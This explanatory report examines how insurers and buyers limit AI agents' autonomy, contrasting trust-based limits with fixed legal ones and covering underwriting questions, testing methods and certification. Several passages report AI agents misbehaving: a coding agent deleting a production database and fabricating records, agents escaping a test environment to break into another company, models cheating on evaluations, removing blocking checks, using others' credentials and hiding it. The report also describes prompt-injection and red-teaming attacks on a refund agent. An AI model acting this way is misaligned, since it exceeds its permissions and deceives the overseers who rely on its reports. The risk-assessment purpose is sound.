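# Insurance and procurement criteria for the autonomy of AI systems

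## What a limit on autonomy is and who sets it

Insurance and procurement criteria for the autonomy of AI systems are the terms on which an insurer agrees to cover, or an organisation agrees to buy, software that acts without a person approving each step. The software is usually an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, such as sending messages, changing records or making payments. Insurers and buyers often pay when an agent does the wrong thing, so they usually limit what it may do alone. The agent may take certain actions by itself, perhaps up to a certain amount, and must stop and ask before doing anything else.

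A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether the claim fits the returns policy and sends the money back. It issues 200,000 refunds a year, or about 550 a day. They average $60, for a total of roughly $12 million a year, though a few requests run into the thousands of dollars. The retailer faces the ordinary problem of deciding how much of that $12 million the agent should be able to send before a person has looked.

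### What counts as autonomy

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a stake in the matter, offers a workable definition of autonomy. It maintains a private standard for AI agents and certifies systems that meet it. In July 2026 it answered a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a global standard setter for finance. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* defines autonomy by how far a system chooses and carries out actions "without contemporaneous human approval". AIUC also considers how wide a range of actions the system has, how long it goes on acting, whether anyone can undo what it did, and what could follow from it.

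Approval reduces an agent's autonomy over an action only if it is contemporaneous, meaning that a person agrees to that particular action at the time. A manager who signed off the refund policy in January has not approved the refund that the agent sends in June, and neither has an auditor who samples the records in July.

The other four terms determine how much the missing approval matters. An agent that can only issue refunds has a narrower range than one that can also edit orders and change customers' bank details. If the refund agent runs unattended over a weekend, it makes more than a thousand payments before staff return. The retailer can cancel store credit that the agent granted by mistake, but it will struggle to recover cash from a fraudster's account. A wrong refund of $6,000 costs a hundred times as much as one of $60.

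*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), from the University of Washington, defines autonomy slightly differently, as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, where the user may be another AI system. Suppose the refund agent must clear every payment with a second agent that assigned it the work. Its autonomy is low by this definition but high by AIUC's, because no human has approved anything. For insurance, AIUC's definition seems better, because a second agent may not be much of a check. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for AI insurance whose lead author works at AIUC, describes a study in which two agents each correctly judged the same scam to be fake. They then agreed with each other instead of verifying anything, and became overconfident about the safety of the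 system they were overseeing.

A drawback of AIUC's definition is that it includes the stakes, so "highly autonomous" can mean either that nobody supervises the agent or that its unsupervised actions have high stakes. Feng and colleagues separate the two by using "agency" for an agent's capacity to act, which depends heavily on its tools. Their example of high autonomy with low agency is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised. An underwriter or buyer needs to know both, and would do well to record separately who approves an action and what the agent can access.

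An agent's capability does not determine its autonomy. As Feng and colleagues point out, a developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and can let a mediocre one run alone on simple, well-bounded tasks. Because the two are separate, insurers and buyers can negotiate a limit on the agent's autonomy, rather than only whether to have the agent at all.

It also means that the limit belongs to a particular deployment. Trout and colleagues compare two certified agents, one that executes trades for a brokerage and one that summarises documents inside a law firm. The model and its safeguards might be identical, yet the chance of a claim and its likely size would differ enormously. AIUC concludes that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a firm has a given deployment under control. The assessor also has to look at the prompts, tools,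 permissions and approval points.

### The forms a limit takes

Under the tightest limit, the agent can only recommend actions. For example, it writes "refund $60, parcel arrived broken", and an employee makes the payment in a system the agent cannot access.

Under a limit one step looser, the agent prepares the payment and sends it once the employee approves. This small formal change reduces the employee's job to not objecting, and a person who clicks "approve" several hundred times a day may stop reading. In draft guidance published in June 2026, the FSB advises financial firms to look for this by investigating cases where staff consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them.

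Requiring approval for every action works best when there are few actions and each one matters. The same draft describes a large bank whose agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to catch them. The bank's analysts can approve every rule before it takes effect because a bank adopts far fewer fraud rules than a retailer pays refunds. An agent can still be useful under such a tight limit. This one has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules and helped to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year, compared with the same period of 2025.

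For high volumes of transactions, the natural limit is a value cap. The agent acts alone up to a set sum, the review threshold, and a person must approve anything larger. The FSB's suggested controls include human approval, or authorisation by two people, for transactions above a certain value. A cap on single payments is not enough by itself. A dishonest customer who persuades the agent to send thirty refunds of $100 collects $3,000 without reaching a $500 threshold. AIUC therefore lists limits on the rate and volume of transactions alongside limits on their value.

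Under an "act and report" arrangement, the agent makes every payment and people check the payments afterwards, or when an alarm goes off. The FSB calls this a human "on the loop" and gives the example of a chatbot that answers routine enquiries and alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated. How much protection this gives depends on whether the action can be undone and how soon somebody checks it.

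The loosest form lets the agent act freely within an operating envelope, meaning the tasks, tools, permissions, amounts and conditions that somebody has approved for it. People set the envelope's limits, monitor overall results and can stop the agent, but they don't review individual refunds. All tighter arrangements have an envelope too, since even an agent that needs approval for each refund should have no access to the payroll system.

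Real deployments mix these forms. The retailer might let its agent pay small refunds freely, report medium ones the same day and ask for approval before paying large ones. In its final guidance of October 2026, the FSB told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. It also dropped an earlier suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", warning that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A new employee with a $500 limit would probably understand what the limit is for and hesitate before splitting a $900 refund in two, but a firm should not assume that an agent would.

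Several published scales grade autonomy by level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, through the levels of driving automation, to the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which it adopts. The five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They are useful for describing who does what, but too coarse for setting terms. For example, a refund agent that asks for approval above $50 and one that asks above $5,000 both make the user an "approver", but no insurer would want to charge the same for both.

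### The parties and their losses

The supplier, which builds or sells the agent, makes the first choices because it decides which approval steps and caps the product can enforce. Its main exposure is to claims from customers and from people the agent harms. Specialist insurers cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* put these potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars for the largest AI developers. By comparison, Munich Re, one of the few companies that insure against errors by AI models, offers up to $50 million in cover.

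The retailer is the buyer when it contracts with the supplier and the policyholder when it takes out insurance. It can lose its own money, data or working systems, which insurers call first-party loss, and it can owe compensation to others, which is liability. Trout and colleagues give an example of each. A coding agent from the software company Replit, told to freeze all changes, deleted a production database and fabricated about 4,000 records. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. The buyer remains responsible even when someone else built the agent. The FSB says financial institutions remain accountable for the results of AI they did not build, and AIUC, discussing a hypothetical unauthorised refund, leaves the institution, not the assessor or the tool's provider, to decide what risk is acceptable.

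An insurer loses money when claims and expenses exceed premiums. It guards against this through underwriting, which means deciding whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price. Trout and colleagues suggest a list of questions for underwriters, including one about autonomy: does the system recommend actions or execute them? Reinsurers, who insure the insurers, worry more about many claims arriving at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market for supplying models to businesses, so one faulty update could produce losses at thousands of policyholders in the same week. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and a single retailer's clean record does not reduce it.

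Regulators are accountable for harm to the public and, in finance, for the stability of the system, though they pay no claims. Governments may end up paying for a catastrophe that private insurers cannot absorb. AI agents can also harm people who never agreed to any limit on their autonomy. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) described companies grappling with who is liable for such acts and whether an autonomous system fits a policy's definition of an attacker. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, argues that a victim's cyber policy will typically respond to unauthorised access, whoever or whatever is behind it. The agent's operator is in a weaker position because its own cyber policy will not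 automatically cover an attack on somebody else.

Because so many parties set limits, one agent can easily be subject to several. For example, the supplier's software might block any refund above $2,000, the insurer might require a person's approval above $500, and the retailer might tell its staff that the limit is $300. If the agent then sends an $800 refund without approval, the software does not stop it, and the insurer's limit determines only who bears the loss.

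### How a policy refers to AI

Four terms describe most of the ways an insurance policy can deal with an AI agent. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from cover. A condition of cover is something the policyholder must do for the insurer to be bound to pay, such as keeping an approval step for large refunds. Affirmative cover explicitly includes AI losses. Silent cover arises when a policy doesn't mention AI but its general wording includes the loss.

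Trout and colleagues expect silent cover to lead to disputes over risks that insurers never priced and often cannot even find in their own books. Insurers have been retreating from it. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Affirmative cover is growing more slowly. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes one example, a policy that the insurer Cowbell will offer to small and medium-sized US businesses from January 2027. It addresses losses from agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, which makes the limit on autonomy part of the definition of the insured event.

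### Limits that move and limits that stay put

Most of the limits described so far are trust-based, meaning they change with evidence about how well the system performs. The FSB gives the example of a financial institution that bars a new agent from all financial transactions until the institution has done more testing, including deliberate attempts to talk the agent into exceeding its bounds. The institution can lift the bar if the tests go well, and can reimpose it later. The FSB warns in its final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A change that makes the earlier evidence unreliable is a material change. The refund agent's performance on last year's model justified its $500 threshold, but may not justify the same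 threshold on this year's model.

A fixed legal limit is set by law and stays the same however well the system performs. In the retailer's software, it can look identical to an insurer's limit, since either can be a line of configuration that sends every refund above $500 to a person. After a year of clean results, the insurer may agree to raise its threshold to $1,000. If a statute required a person to decide refunds above $500, the retailer would break the law by raising the threshold, even if the system made very few errors.

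## Limits that the law fixes however good the system is

Anyone setting the terms for an AI agent should list the fixed legal limits first, because no test result can raise them. Otherwise, they may waste money testing an agent for work it cannot lawfully do. For example, a health plan in California might want an agent to read doctors' requests for treatment and deny the ones it finds medically unnecessary. The plan might spend a year testing the agent and find that it makes fewer mistakes than the plan's own physicians, and an insurer might offer cover based on the results. The agent still could not lawfully deny any of the requests, because California reserves that decision for a clinician.

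### A test for sorting limits

Many laws call for human oversight of AI, but only some of them set fixed limits. A limit is fixed if it would still apply to a system that never made a mistake. Otherwise it is trust-based, even though a legislature wrote it.

It helps to check separately whether a rule's wording and the reason for the rule depend on how well the system performs, since the answers can differ. A legislature may ban something outright because it worries about errors that today's systems make. The ban binds companies until somebody amends it, so whether a rule belongs on the list of fixed limits depends on its wording. The reason gives a rough idea of how long the rule will last. If the only argument for a rule is that machines make mistakes, it will come under pressure once they rarely do.

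### Decisions reserved for a clinician

The clearest case is the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), which provides that an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide what is medically necessary, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*.

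The law does not let a tool deny care, however accurate it is. The legislature did expect the tools to get better, since the law requires plans to review their tools' performance periodically and revise them to improve accuracy. The same section of the code also bars human staff without the right clinical licence from denying care, including a claims clerk with a perfect record.

The more natural reading of the law is that an agent may approve care by itself. The prohibition covers denials, delays and modifications, but not approvals. The next sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which could be read to include approvals, but it refers back to a subdivision that restricts only denials and modifications. A plan would want its lawyers to agree with this reading before relying on it.

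Illinois has a similar law for therapy, in force since 1 August 2025. The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect clients' emotions or mental states, or hold any therapeutic conversation with a client. AI may handle scheduling and billing, and it may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. A company may not offer therapy to the public, online or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

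One agent working for a therapy practice could therefore book appointments freely, need a signature on every treatment plan, and be barred from replying when a client writes that she can't sleep. These limits would apply however well the agent performed. They might not apply if the product were described differently, because the Act exempts public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. An underwriter assessing a "wellness companion" therefore has reason to read the advertising as closely as the test reports.

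### What the European Union bans outright

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits certain practices. *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text from before this year's amendments, lists harmful manipulation, certain kinds of social scoring, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Most of these bans go further than limiting autonomy, and they are included here because they apply even if a person approves everything the system does.

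Most of the bans clearly apply however good the system is. A system designed to manipulate people into harmful decisions does more damage the better it works. The ban on social scoring covers bad treatment that is unrelated to the setting where the data came from, or out of proportion to the person's behaviour, and even a perfectly accurate score can lead to either. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the banned practices as inherently violating fundamental rights, which is an objection to the practices themselves.

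The rule on predicting crime comes closer to a limit on autonomy. Nobody may use AI to assess a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits. But the police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), a scholarly study, divides the Act's prohibitions into absolute ones and relative ones, which have exceptions. The most elaborate exceptions apply to police use of live facial recognition in public places. Such use is unlawful unless it is strictly necessary for a listed purpose, such as finding an abducted person or preventing an imminent threat to life, and a judge or independent authority must normally authorise each use beforehand. Greater accuracy is not among the listed purposes. Even with permission, the police may not make a decision that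 has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. The Act's recitals, which explain its reasons, mention both the biased results that inaccurate systems can produce and the feeling of constant surveillance, which a more accurate system would hardly relieve.

The newest ban is absolute for some AI systems but depends on the supplier's safeguards for others. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. A supplier may not sell a system intended for this purpose, however well it performs. But a supplier of a general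 image generator breaks the rule only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The recitals accept safeguards that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, so the supplier of a general generator can use test results to show that it complies.

Breaking Article 5 can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). About a year after the original bans took effect in February 2025, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

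### The two-person check

Article 14 of the same Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used in recruitment, credit decisions and policing. Most of its requirements are a matter of degree. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A supplier with good evidence can presumably argue for lighter oversight, but never for a system that people cannot effectively oversee.

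Article 14(5) is stricter. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, for instance by matching a face in a crowd to a database, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces justifies this check by the significant consequences of an incorrect match. But the article makes no allowance for accuracy, so two people would still have to check each match even if the system never produced an incorrect one and the reason for checking were gone. The article has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat the double check as disproportionate.

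The two-person check is not in force yet. The Omnibus postponed these high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas of use, which include biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A three-year contract signed this month would still be running when the check takes effect, so the buyer should settle now who will pay for the second person.

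### Rights with exceptions, and permissions a system can earn

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has a broader rule. Article 22, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" when the effect on them is significant. This applies even to a flawless system, so a vendor's test results can't lift the limit. The rule has exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

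The AI Omnibus did not change Article 22. A separate proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and was still going through the EU's legislative process on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Anyone relying on the present wording should check the proposal's current status.

Under the sorting test, Britain's requirement for a human driver is trust-based, even though it is set by statute. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally, under safety principles that must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A car that never made a mistake would qualify, so manufacturers have good reason to collect safety data.

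American policy on nuclear weapons has a weaker legal footing than a statute. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, and it set no level of accuracy at which the commitment would lapse. The review is a statement of policy, so a later administration can replace it without asking Congress. Governments restrict their own agencies' use of AI through similar documents, such as Canada's directive on automated decisions and American procurement memoranda, and those limits last only as long as the documents stay in force.

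### Why a legislature might ignore performance

Many of these rules are based on the idea of a right to have a human decide. The paper *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States among those that have endorsed such a right in some form. The right's foundations are less settled. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) observed that no jurisdiction had defined it precisely, and Shany (2023) examines whether the case for it resembles the cases that won recognition for earlier human rights.

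Accountability is probably the strongest practical reason for these limits. When a health plan in California denies treatment, it must give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. That person has a licence to lose and can explain the decision to a colleague. An AI agent has no licence or career to lose, however low its error rate. But accountability may not justify requiring a physician to decide each case, because a law could make a named physician answerable for everything the agent decides, much as an airline answers for its autopilot.

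People also need a way to contest decisions. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal principle that the state must treat people fairly before it takes something from them. Even when a system is accurate, the losing party will want to know why she lost and to put her case to somebody who can change the result. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) notes that lawyers can cross-examine a human official but not an algorithm. Lawyers can, however, test an algorithm in a way they can't test a physician. If it scores an applicant 0.73 and the threshold is 0.80, her lawyer can change one fact at a time and see which changes would have reversed the decision. The need to contest decisions is therefore a good argument for human review on appeal and for access to test the system, but a weaker one for having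 a person make every first decision.

The argument from dignity is that people deserve to have another person consider them as individuals. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, contend that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Ben Green similarly argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that algorithms follow predetermined rules and cannot adapt to novel or marginal circumstances, so individual justice needs human judgement where a decision depends on ethics and context. His point about adapting is dated, because current AI models cope with unfamiliar cases far better than the scoring tools that governments were using in 2021. The claim that people deserve a human's consideration doesn't depend on what AI can do, but it assumes that the human pays attention, and a physician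 who spends thirty seconds on a file before refusing an operation shows the patient very little respect.

Legitimacy concerns who has the authority to decide. A judge's sentence is binding because a public institution appointed her to pass it, and software would not gain that authority by predicting the right sentence more reliably. However, in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese reviews Huq's article and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to calls for decisions by AI. Years of good results across society might well bring about that change, but one vendor's test report would not.

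The remaining reason for a flat rule is distrust of the evidence. *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024), an analysis of the Californian bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, accepts that AI can make decisions far more accurately than humans can. But the committee worried that biased data often contaminates AI models and that their inferences are often inscrutable, so the bias can hide behind an appearance of neutrality. On this view, a plan that reports excellent accuracy may be honestly mistaken. A flat rule also spares the regulator from judging test reports written by companies that want to pass.

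Of these reasons, only distrust of the evidence weakens as the evidence improves. If independent auditors followed an agent's decisions for five years, compared outcomes for every group of patients, and could trace how it reached each answer, most of the committee's worry would be gone. But the agent would still have no licence that could be revoked, a refused patient would still want a hearing, and people who believe a machine should not make the decision would still believe that.

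Politicians tend to mix reasons of principle with claims about performance. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote the California law, said in a statement reported by The Almanac's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* (2024) that AI "should never replace the expertise and judgment of physicians". That is a principle, and no test could refute it. He added that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's unique medical history, which is a claim about performance and could turn out to be false. A legislature that relies mainly on claims about performance should set a date to review its rule.

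### What if the machine is better?

The main objection to fixed limits is that they do harm once machines outperform people. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than a physician, requiring the physician leads to more mistakes. According to Coglianese, Huq finds each justification for a right to a human decision inadequate and would replace that right with a right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. Langford (2020) similarly asks critics of automated public decisions to compare machine failures with human ones.

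The objection is serious, but its strength depends on how the limit works. Suppose the health plan receives 10,000 requests for care that patients need. Its physicians, working alone, would wrongly refuse 5% of them, or 500. The agent alone would wrongly refuse 2%, or 200. A law that kept the agent out altogether would therefore leave 300 more patients without treatment.

The Californian law, if it does allow an agent to approve care, has a different effect. The agent approves 9,800 of the requests and passes the other 200 to a physician. If she makes mistakes on these at her usual rate of 5%, she wrongly refuses 10. She will probably do worse, because the cases the agent got wrong are likely to be hard and because human reviewers often accept a machine's recommendation. But even if she always agreed with the agent, the total would be 200, the same as for the agent alone, so a human check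 on refusals cannot increase the number of wrongful refusals for patients who need the care.

The check has other drawbacks. The plan must pay the physicians, and some patients wait, though the law limits the wait to five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, once the plan has the information it needs. The plan will also pay for some unnecessary treatment, because physicians will overturn some correct refusals. A legislature could reasonably accept these drawbacks to protect patients from wrongful denials.

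Illinois's law is harder to defend against the objection, because it blocks help as well as harm. For someone who cannot find or afford a therapist, the alternative to an AI therapist may be no therapist at all. If AI therapy became as good as human therapy, the law would leave some people untreated, and its defenders would have to argue that accountability or dignity justified this. The Act's statement of purpose mentions protecting consumers from "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". That wording seems to reflect distrust of the evidence, and it leaves unclear what Illinois would do about a well-regulated system with a good record.

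Defenders of fixed limits reply that calling a system "better" assumes an agreed right answer. There is one for whether a scan will reveal a tumour, but how much pain a patient should endure before a plan pays for surgery is partly a question of values. They also argue that an average can hide concentrated harm. If all 200 of the agent's mistakes fell on patients with the same rare disease, the lower overall error rate would be little comfort to them. An algorithm is more likely than a group of physicians to fail in this way because it applies the same reasoning to every case.

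Legislatures can also change fixed limits. The EU amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force, adding bans and delaying the oversight rules. That is quick for a legislature but slow compared with the development of AI, and waiting for the law to change harms people who would have been better off with the machine.

A fixed limit seems most justified when it protects individuals from serious adverse decisions but still lets the system make favourable ones, and least justified when it blocks help that people can't get elsewhere. Green similarly thinks that a general right to human decisions may be inadvisable, even though some decisions need human judgement.

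### The two kinds of limit side by side

For an insurer or buyer, the difference is who can change the limit and what happens when somebody ignores it.

| | Trust-based limit | Fixed legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | Usually the insurer, buyer or supplier; sometimes a regulator, as with self-driving cars in Britain | A legislature |
| What moves it | Test results, claims, incidents and material changes to the system | Amendment or repeal, or a court's reading of the text |
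| Who can waive it | The party that imposed it, such as an insurer agreeing in writing to a higher review threshold | Nobody by private agreement, unless the law gives someone the choice, as the GDPR does with explicit consent |
| Who bears the burden of proof | Whoever wants the agent to have more autonomy must show that it performs well enough | Evidence of good performance is beside the point; a company can argue only that the rule does not apply, that an exception does, or that it complied |
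| What a breach brings | Loss of cover, a claim for damages or the end of the contract | Fines, orders from a regulator and sometimes prosecution |

Under the law on denials in the last row, California's regulator can impose a penalty for each failure to comply, and a wilful violation by a health care service plan is a crime. The law also covers a plan that works through another company using such a tool.

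### The strictest limit governs

When several limits apply to the same action, the agent has to stay within the strictest one. None of the laws above reserves an ordinary refund for a person, so the refund agent's limits are negotiable, although a retailer in Europe should consider whether refusing a very large refund could affect a customer enough to fall under Article 22. The lowest of the three limits imagined earlier is the retailer's own $300, so the agent should stop and ask there. After a good year, the retailer might raise its limit to the insurer's $500, but to go higher it would also have to persuade the insurer.

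The health plan's agent may approve claims on similar terms. The plan might let it approve treatment costing up to $5,000 and raise that limit as results come in. But the agent may not deny any claim on grounds of medical necessity, whatever the treatment costs. If an insurer offered to cover automated denials below $1,000, the plan could not lawfully use that cover. Nor would it be enough for the insurer to require that "an employee" approve each denial, because California requires a clinician who has considered the patient's records. The safest design lets the agent issue approvals but gives it no means of issuing denials. The plan can then concentrate its testing on approvals, where good results could justify giving the agent more freedom.

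## What evidence insurers and buyers ask for

A company has to persuade an insurer or a buyer that its agent can handle the actions the law permits. AI agents have no long claims history, so assessors rely on questionnaires, test results, certificates and, if the agent is already in use, its own record. The questionnaire usually comes first because it is cheap and the answers show which tests are worth paying for.

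### The underwriter's questions

Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether the system recommends actions or executes them, how much human oversight there is, and how open-ended the use is. They also suggest asking whether the agent deals with customers or only with staff, whether it works alone or with other agents, and how much it transforms what it receives. An agent that turns forty emails into a settlement offer is harder to check than one that copies an order number into a form.

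The retailer's refund agent makes payments and deals with the public. Its task is narrow, but customers can write anything to it, including instructions meant to mislead it.

Some of the most useful questions may be about the people in charge. Trout and colleagues would ask who manages the AI risk, what powers they have, and whether they can explain basic safeguards such as the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of three risky permissions: processing untrusted input, accessing non-public data, and communicating externally or making significant internal changes. An agent with all three can read a malicious message, look up private information and send it to the attacker.

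The refund agent breaks this rule because it reads messages from strangers, looks up their orders and sends money out. The retailer could comply by having an employee make every payment, or by replacing free-text messages with a form on which customers choose from fixed reasons. Either change would make the agent much less useful, so many firms will prefer to break the rule and rely on other safeguards. An underwriter can reasonably accept this if the person in charge knows about the agent's three permissions and can explain what stops an attack.

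Trout and colleagues also want to see override rates, or how often people reject what the agent proposes. A low rate is hard to interpret. If employees reject 10 of 1,000 proposed refunds, the agent may be very accurate, or the employees may have stopped reading. The retailer can find out by planting 50 proposed refunds it knows are wrong. If employees catch 45 of them, they probably catch about 90% of real mistakes too, so with 10 rejections, the agent probably made about 11 mistakes. If they catch only 5, it probably made about 100.

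The applicant should back its answers with documents. AIUC lists what a file on a high-risk deployment might contain, including the versions of the model and other components, the agent's permissions, the actions that a person must approve, the test results and their limitations, and any unresolved findings. It advises prioritizing records of what the agent did, such as each tool it used and the result, over records of its reasoning, since the reasoning a model displays may differ from the steps it took. In a dispute over an $800 refund, the log of the payment and any approval would matter far more than the agent's explanation.

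According to Trout and colleagues, policyholders often answer questionnaires incorrectly, because they misunderstand the questions or deliberately misrepresent the facts, and the answers describe only one moment in the year. Documents only partly fix these weaknesses, so Trout and colleagues also want outside testers to examine the system.

### What each kind of test can show

The simplest test is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that produces comparable scores for different models. The AI security company Gray Swan publishes one called the Frontier Hazard Tracker, part of which measures how well models resist malicious instructions hidden in their prompts. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives attack success rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An underwriter who learned that the refund agent ran on the Nvidia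 model would have good reason to ask what other safeguards protect the payments.

But benchmark scores are little help in estimating the cost of a particular deployment. Another part of the tracker measures how often models cheat to earn a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, warns that even a small rate adds up because agents get many chances to cheat each day. If each of the retailer's 550 daily refunds offered such a chance, a rate of 0.8% would mean about four dishonest actions a day. But nobody knows how many refunds do, so the retailer can't turn the score into a forecast. Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for sorting applicants and spotting trends, but less useful for setting a price.

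A performance evaluation tests the agent on the job it will do. The retailer could take 2,000 of last year's refund requests and have experienced staff agree on the right answer to each, since some of the original decisions were wrong. It could then run the requests through a copy of the agent. The share the agent gets wrong is its failure rate with its own prompts and safeguards. Trout and colleagues propose using such rates as a stand-in for the loss tables that insurers have for older risks. They point out that an industry average would hide differences between agents, and that old claims would describe systems that companies have since replaced.

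The rate applies only to the kind of case in the sample. If just six of the 2,000 requests were for more than $1,000, the evaluation would provide almost no evidence about large refunds, which worry insurers most. The retailer would do better to test large requests separately and in greater numbers. It can calculate how many trials it needs to support a given failure rate.

Red teaming, or adversarial testing, means trying to make the agent fail. A tester might pose as a customer, claim to be a manager, or hide an instruction in a photograph of a damaged parcel. Trout and colleagues recommend testing agents in long conversations, because an agent that refuses a request at first may give in by the tenth attempt. OpenAI now uses AI agents with large amounts of computing power to search for failures in its models. These agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks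 that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

The success rate of such attacks may differ from the rate of actual fraud. If 3 of 100 attacks work, the share of fraudulent refunds may be below 3%, because most customers are honest. But fraudsters share what works, so next month they may all be using one of the three successful attacks, and far more than 3% of them would succeed.

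Trout and colleagues also say that red teaming puts a bound on how severe a loss could be. This seems to overstate what red teaming shows, because a tester who extracts $6,000 has proved only that an attacker can take at least that much. A more skilled tester might have taken $60,000. A limit that the agent cannot change, such as a payment account that never holds more than $20,000, gives a firmer upper bound.

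The fourth kind of test, fault injection or "chaos testing", involves breaking something on purpose to see how the agent responds. The tester might make the payment system stop replying just after it has sent a refund. A badly designed agent will assume that the refund failed and send it again. Where several agents work together, the tester can corrupt the output of one and see whether the others detect the error. Fault injection is a good way to find failures that appear only when something else has gone wrong, but it covers only the faults the tester thought of.

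In all of these tests, the assessor needs to check how the agent got its result. A refund agent that found the expected answers in a test file could score 100% without being able to judge refund claims. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). For example, they looked up answers online or probed the test software. When asked afterwards, they admitted it less than half the time.

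How thoroughly a tester can examine a system depends on how much access the applicant gives. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers charge meaningfully lower premiums to applicants who give deeper access. The discount would make applicants more willing to accept the security risk and extra work involved.

### Four standards

Few insurers or buyers have the staff to run all this for every applicant, so many will look for a certificate. Trout and colleagues compare four standards and frameworks.

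| | ISO 42001 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer and first release | International Organization for Standardization, 2023 | US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2023 | Cloud Security Alliance, 2025 | AIUC, 2025 |
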